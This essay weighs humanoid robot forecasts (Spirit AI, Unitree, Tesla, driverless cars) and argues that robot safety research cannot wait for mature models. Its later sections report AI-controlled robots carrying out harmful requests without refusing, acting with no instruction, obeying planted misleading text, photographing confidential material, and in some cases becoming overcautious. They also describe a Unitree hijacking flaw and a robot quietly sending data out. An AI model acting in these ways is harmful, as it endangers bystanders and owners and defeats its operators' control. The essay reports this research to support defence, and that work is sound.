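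Unitree fits this pattern less well. Four weeks before the company's listing, Irving Chen said the breakthrough could be five years away. Optimism might have raised demand for the shares at that point, so his caution is more believable. Wang Xingxing gave his widest range the day after the listing, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted how poorly it matched investors' enthusiasm.

However, Wang had reason to be cautious at that point. Unitree had already raised its money, and a founder who promises new shareholders a lot may have to answer to them later, and possibly to the regulator. By mid-October the shares had fallen far below their peak, so an optimistic forecast had become more useful to him. GPT-6 came out in the same weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much the share price and the new model each influenced what he said.

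Sceptics such as Brooks also have interests at stake. He founded Robust AI, which sells wheeled robots to warehouses and factories that humanoid makers also want as customers, and he has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. In January 2026 he argued that the humanoids then getting attention had not demonstrated practical work and that their batteries lasted minutes rather than hours. But a month earlier CATL had announced the use of Spirit AI's robots on its battery line, and 1X was advertising a four-hour battery life for NEO.

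### Driverless cars came late

Executives have made similar forecasts about driverless cars. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as about 2018. By his count, none had come true.

That count depends on Brooks's strict definition of "driverless", which excludes any car that a person can help from a distance. In 2025 Google's sister company Waymo ran taxis in five American cities with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff could guide the cars when they got stuck. If those taxis count as driverless, some of the executives were several years too early rather than completely wrong.

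The same passenger would say Brooks was too pessimistic. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He now accepts that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he doesn't count it because of the human help. People will have the same argument about household robots. If a robot with a remote operator counts, useful ones could reach homes well before 2034.

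Human help can also hide how much work remains. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Their software treats a dark light as a stop sign, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a person. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A company with 10,000 household robots could face a similar queue if a faulty update left them all needing help on the same evening.

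Elon Musk has made forecasts about both self-driving cars and humanoid robots. In October 2025 he said Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of that year. The service had started with 30, each with an employee on board to step in, and by November he was talking only about doubling the fleet. That is a reason to give less weight to his suggestion that the Optimus humanoid could be ready to ship to customers in 2027.

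Brooks's own record also looks better than it should, because he worded many of his predictions as "no earlier than" a given date. Such a prediction is right whether the technology arrives late or never. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30 percent of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, so his prediction was safe, but readers could learn little from it about what would happen. The forecast of "at least eight years" for household robots has the same weakness.

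### AI software came early

For AI software, by contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of recent results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress.

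The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected models to score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but they had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

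Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Their forecasts were much better than those of driverless-car executives, which suggests that a forecast can be useful even when the forecaster has something to sell.

Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People underestimated the software's abilities much more than the speed of its economic effects.

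### Which record fits robot brains?

The record of software forecasts is a better guide to Gao's 2027 milestone than to his later stages, because one laboratory could reach the milestone with one good model, without a factory, a safety standard or customers. Robots can also now benefit directly from progress in language models, and Wang Xingxing cited this when he shortened his forecast.

But the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores is a poor guide to how quickly robots will learn tasks such as folding a shirt. A computer can check many answers to a mathematics problem in seconds, while a robot has to attempt a task in real time and may break something.

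Todd's rule of thumb gives a rough adjustment to Gao's date. When Gao spoke to Reuters, mid-2027 was a little over nine months away. If robot executives are as optimistic as the heads of AI companies have been, the milestone should take between nine and 28 months from then, which makes mid-2027 the early end of a range that runs to the start of 2029. Robot executives may well be less accurate, because they have to deal with hardware and have a shorter record.

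The record of driverless cars is more relevant to home robots than to Gao's milestone. Cars could drive sensibly on most roads long before companies were willing to remove the driver, and much of the remaining work concerned rare situations. Rare failures hardly affect Gao's milestone because it requires only a sensible attempt, but a robot left alone in a family's kitchen has to handle rare situations, as a driverless car does.

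In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that forecasters go wrong when they jump between the different speeds at which people invent a technology and put it to use. He allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Recent AI software has developed faster than that, but his distinction between invention and use still helps. Gao makes this distinction by treating software, factories, shops and homes separately in his forecast, and reading mid-2027 as the date for a household robot would be the mistake Brooks describes.

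Production is the clearest limit on how fast robots can spread. The total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by about 38 percent a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very high for any complex technology. Spirit AI's goal for household robots would require output to grow about as fast, by a third to a half every year, for twice as long.

Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10 percent of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If the world makes 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and sends every one to an American home, output would then have to nearly quadruple each year. Chinese makers have recently grown about that fast, but from a base of a few thousand robots. The 2030 forecast is not credible, however quickly the software improves.

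## Can robot safety research wait until the models mature?

Reuters asked Gao about safety shortly after American AI companies called for slower development of advanced language models, following hacking incidents involving AI agents. Gao said that an AI going rogue was a less pressing concern for robots for now because their models were too immature. He said research on advanced safety and alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) would become "much more actionable" once robot models reached a "GPT-4.0" era. Spirit AI currently relies on force-triggered braking as "a baseline safety policy", according to AsiaOne.

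Waiting for robot models to reach a GPT-4 stage, which he didn't recommend, could delay safety research until around spring 2030. That date assumes that robots reach his GPT-3 milestone in mid-2027 and then take another 34 months, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4's release in March 2023. By spring 2030, on his timetable, robots would have worked among the public in shops for about a year and a half.

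Anyone who used his remarks to argue for waiting would need three premises:

1. Robot models are too immature to do serious harm through their decisions.
2. Force limits and brakes prevent most of the harm that immature robots can do.
3. Safety research achieves little until the models are more capable.

Gao said something narrower than the first of these, since he was talking only about robots going rogue.

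### What a brake can prevent

Gao didn't describe Spirit AI's system in detail. The usual design compares the torque (turning force) at each joint with the torque that the movement alone should need:

τ_contact = τ_measured − τ_expected

The robot measures joint torque with sensors or from motor currents. Software calculates the expected torque from the arm's weight, position and acceleration, plus any load the robot is carrying. Any difference between the two must come from touching something. If the difference is small, the controller lets the arm give way like a spring instead of pushing harder. If it exceeds a set limit, the controller stops the robot. "Whole-body" control does this at every joint, so the robot also reacts if its elbow presses against someone.

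This works well against crushing. If a slow arm traps a hand against a shelf, the force builds up gradually and the robot has time to stop. A blow is harder to soften. When a moving part hits a hand that can't move away, the peak force is roughly:

F = v · √(m · k)

Here v is the speed, m is the effective mass of the moving part and k is the stiffness of the hand. At 0.5 metres per second, with a mass of 4 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the force peaks at about 270 newtons, the weight of 28 kilograms, after about 11 milliseconds. A brake that responds to force therefore has very little time to act, so engineers also have to keep the arm light and slow near people.

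*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of protection "action safety" and distinguishes it from "decision safety", which concerns whether an action makes sense in its context. A robot uses no more force to put a hot pan beside a toddler than to put it on a trivet. The wrong box of medicine feels much like the right one, which would matter if Spirit AI's robots ever work in JD.com's pharmacies. A robot told to put a phone on a lit stove can obey without reaching its force limit.

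*Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that stopping can itself be dangerous if the robot is holding something hot or sharp. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulation by letting an ordinary VLA begin a forbidden task, then handing control to a version trained not to do it. Some versions never turned on a stove when they were in control from the start, but always did when they took over halfway. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

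So the second premise is true of crushing, partly true of collisions and false of bad decisions.

### Harm without bad intentions

Gao is probably right that today's VLAs won't go rogue, if that means pursuing their own aims. But a robot can do harm just by carrying out a request competently.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built pairs of tasks that need the same movement, one safe and one hazardous, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained π0 only on safe tasks and ran it on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby. It completed 46.0 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the hazardous ones. In simulation, four models completed more hazardous tasks as they got better at safe ones, because nothing in their training taught them to tell the two apart.

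Stating a harmful purpose made almost no difference either. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave π0.5 five ordinary jobs in a simulated kitchen and added a reason to each. It succeeded 97 percent of the time when the reason was harmless and 95 to 97 percent of the time when the reason was to hurt a person or an animal. Separate text filters caught most of the bluntly worded requests but few of those that only implied harm.

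Some models act even without a request. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six models an empty instruction, as might happen if speech recognition failed. All six started moving in every trial, and five of them completed an unrequested task in 31 to 94 percent of trials. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, which has no examples of a robot keeping still after an instruction. The trials were simulated in one kitchen, with models tuned for it, so the percentages may not apply to other robots. Other VLAs probably have the same gap in their training data, because most developers train them in much the same way.

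### Robots that borrow a capable brain

Gao's point about immaturity applies to dedicated robot models. It doesn't apply to GPT-6 or Claude, which engineers have already connected to robots.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six such language models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with a real robot arm. Some tasks were harmful from the start. In others the danger appeared along the way, as when a cat jumped into a laundry basket just as the robot was about to put a dumbbell in it. Depending on the model, 9 to 77 percent of runs ended in harm or a near miss, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

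*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports worse results for three GPT-6 models on 36 tasks. The models never refused or asked for confirmation, and 72 to 94 percent of runs reached an unsafe outcome. Giving GPT-6 Astra more time to reason raised its rate of unsafe outcomes from 72 to 94 percent, apparently because it became better at finishing the job. In tests where outsiders had planted misleading text in material the models read, the models followed that text 82 to 91 percent of the time.

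These figures don't show how often such robots would do harm in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task around a danger. Sun and Zhang also counted offensive drawings as unsafe outcomes, and they ran only five tasks on a real arm, once each. But language models often refuse harmful requests in chat, so the lack of any refusals suggests that their training to refuse carries over poorly to robots. *The case for physical AI safety* gives another example, in which Claude steered a robot to photograph confidential material for a user.

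Results on refusal vary a lot between set-ups. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which AI-controlled robots refused openly malicious commands, but researchers still got them to do hazardous things. Zhu and colleagues found that some models became too cautious when a real person was present. A company therefore can't assume that a language model will be as safe in its robot as it was in someone else's test.

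Recognising danger is a separate problem. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) showed that models judged physical risks better from text than from images or video. *ARC* (2026) reported that the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, all violated at least 30 percent of the safety constraints when they had to take account of a robot's limits, physics and camera images together. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported significant gains in following safety instructions with a newer robotics model, so the 30 percent figure is probably out of date.

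Gao may have been thinking only of models like Spirit AI's own, since he expects robots run by a single network to replace those that have a separate planner. If so, his first premise applies to one design, not to the whole industry.

### Security doesn't depend on the model

An attacker can take control of a robot without fooling its model, so the risk of hijacking exists however immature the model is. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, that could give a nearby attacker full control. A compromised robot could then attack others within range. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes. The security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 sent data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying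 its owner.

Barez wants robots to have an emergency brake and zones around people that their arms can't enter, and neither should depend on the AI being right. Robots of the same type usually run the same software, so one flaw can affect all of them. If an attacker exploits that flaw, a brake helps only if the attacker can't switch it off. Gao's baseline is good if Spirit AI has built the brake this way, but he didn't tell Reuters whether it is independent of the robot's other software.

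### What researchers would gain by waiting

Safety tests on weak models can mislead. Karne and Balaji also tested a model called OpenVLA-OFT, which completed none of the 560 requests that came with a reason. It failed even the harmless ones because the extra sentence disrupted its performance. The model would have looked safe to a researcher who tested only harmful requests, but those results would have shown nothing about its safety.

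Most of today's failures also come from clumsiness, which companies have to fix anyway if they want to sell robots. *The case for physical AI safety* concedes this, although it argues for starting now. Robot designs may change too. Many safeguards check a plan written in words, so they would have nothing to check if a robot used a world model that plans without words.

These are reasons to choose research projects carefully, but several teams have already made progress with current models. Chen and colleagues got around the problem of clumsiness by recording how far a robot went towards causing harm. In simulation, π0 completed 33 percent of hazardous tasks but reached the brink of harm in 61 percent. They then included examples of a robot backing away from hazardous requests in the model's training data. On the real arm, completion of hazardous tasks fell from 39.6 to 0.4 percent, while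 completion of safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4 percent.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to keep still and hold on to the object when it had to abandon a task. The retrained model completed the forbidden tasks in 1.3 percent of takeovers, compared with 99.7 percent for the original model, and dropped nothing. The method suits only tasks where holding on is safe. Zhu and colleagues added a separate model that reviews the request, each action and any step the robot can't undo. Four of the six language models did no harm on the real arm with this added model, though 13 tasks are too few to show that they are safe.

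Gao is partly right about capability. In simulation, the refusals that Chen and colleagues trained were least reliable when the safe and hazardous tasks looked alike, as with handing things to a baby. A model that understands more of the scene might do better. But the history of language models doesn't support waiting for GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and published the result a year before GPT-4 came out. By Gao's analogy, useful alignment research on robots should be possible by mid-2027 at the latest.

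### What gets harder later

Training data is the clearest reason to start early. If Spirit AI's contractors also recorded when a person would stop, ask or put something down, the company could teach its models to do the same. Adding those examples later would mean paying for new recordings or generating them by computer. Robot training may also weaken what a model already knows. Karne and Balaji could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the internal numbers of ordinary vision-language models, but less well after robot training. Differences in wording between the two kinds of request may explain part of the near-perfect result.

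Another reason not to wait is that committees are already drafting standards for humanoids and can use only the evidence that exists. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, concludes that safety benchmarks have not kept up with what the models can do. George Pappas, who co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), told Penn Today that alignment had not progressed as much for robots as for chatbots. He and his co-authors want several layers of protection that take account of context.

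Research on which requests a robot should refuse, and how it should stop, needs to start before robot models reach a GPT-4 stage. For dedicated vision-language-action models (VLAs), research on robots that scheme against their owners can reasonably come later.

### Who faces the risk, and when

| Stage | Date | People near the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | Now to September 2028, according to Gao | Trained adults who know where the stop button is |
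| Shops and services | About September 2028, according to Gao | Customers of any age, with no training |
| GPT-4 stage | About spring 2030, if robots keep pace with language models | |
| Homes | 2034 or later, according to Spirit AI | Children, older people and visitors, often with nobody able to step in |

In a factory, the employer decides what the robot does, so harmful requests should be rare and collisions are the main danger. Force limits suit that setting. In a shop, strangers may be able to talk to the robot, and any of them could ask for something harmful or confuse it by accident. Decision safety therefore becomes urgent in shops, the second stage of Gao's order, before the models are mature by his measure.

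Researchers seem to have more time to make home robots safe, but only if companies leave homes until later, and 1X is already marketing NEO to households. A remote operator can refuse a dangerous request made to a robot. As companies withdraw these operators, families will depend more on the model to refuse such requests.
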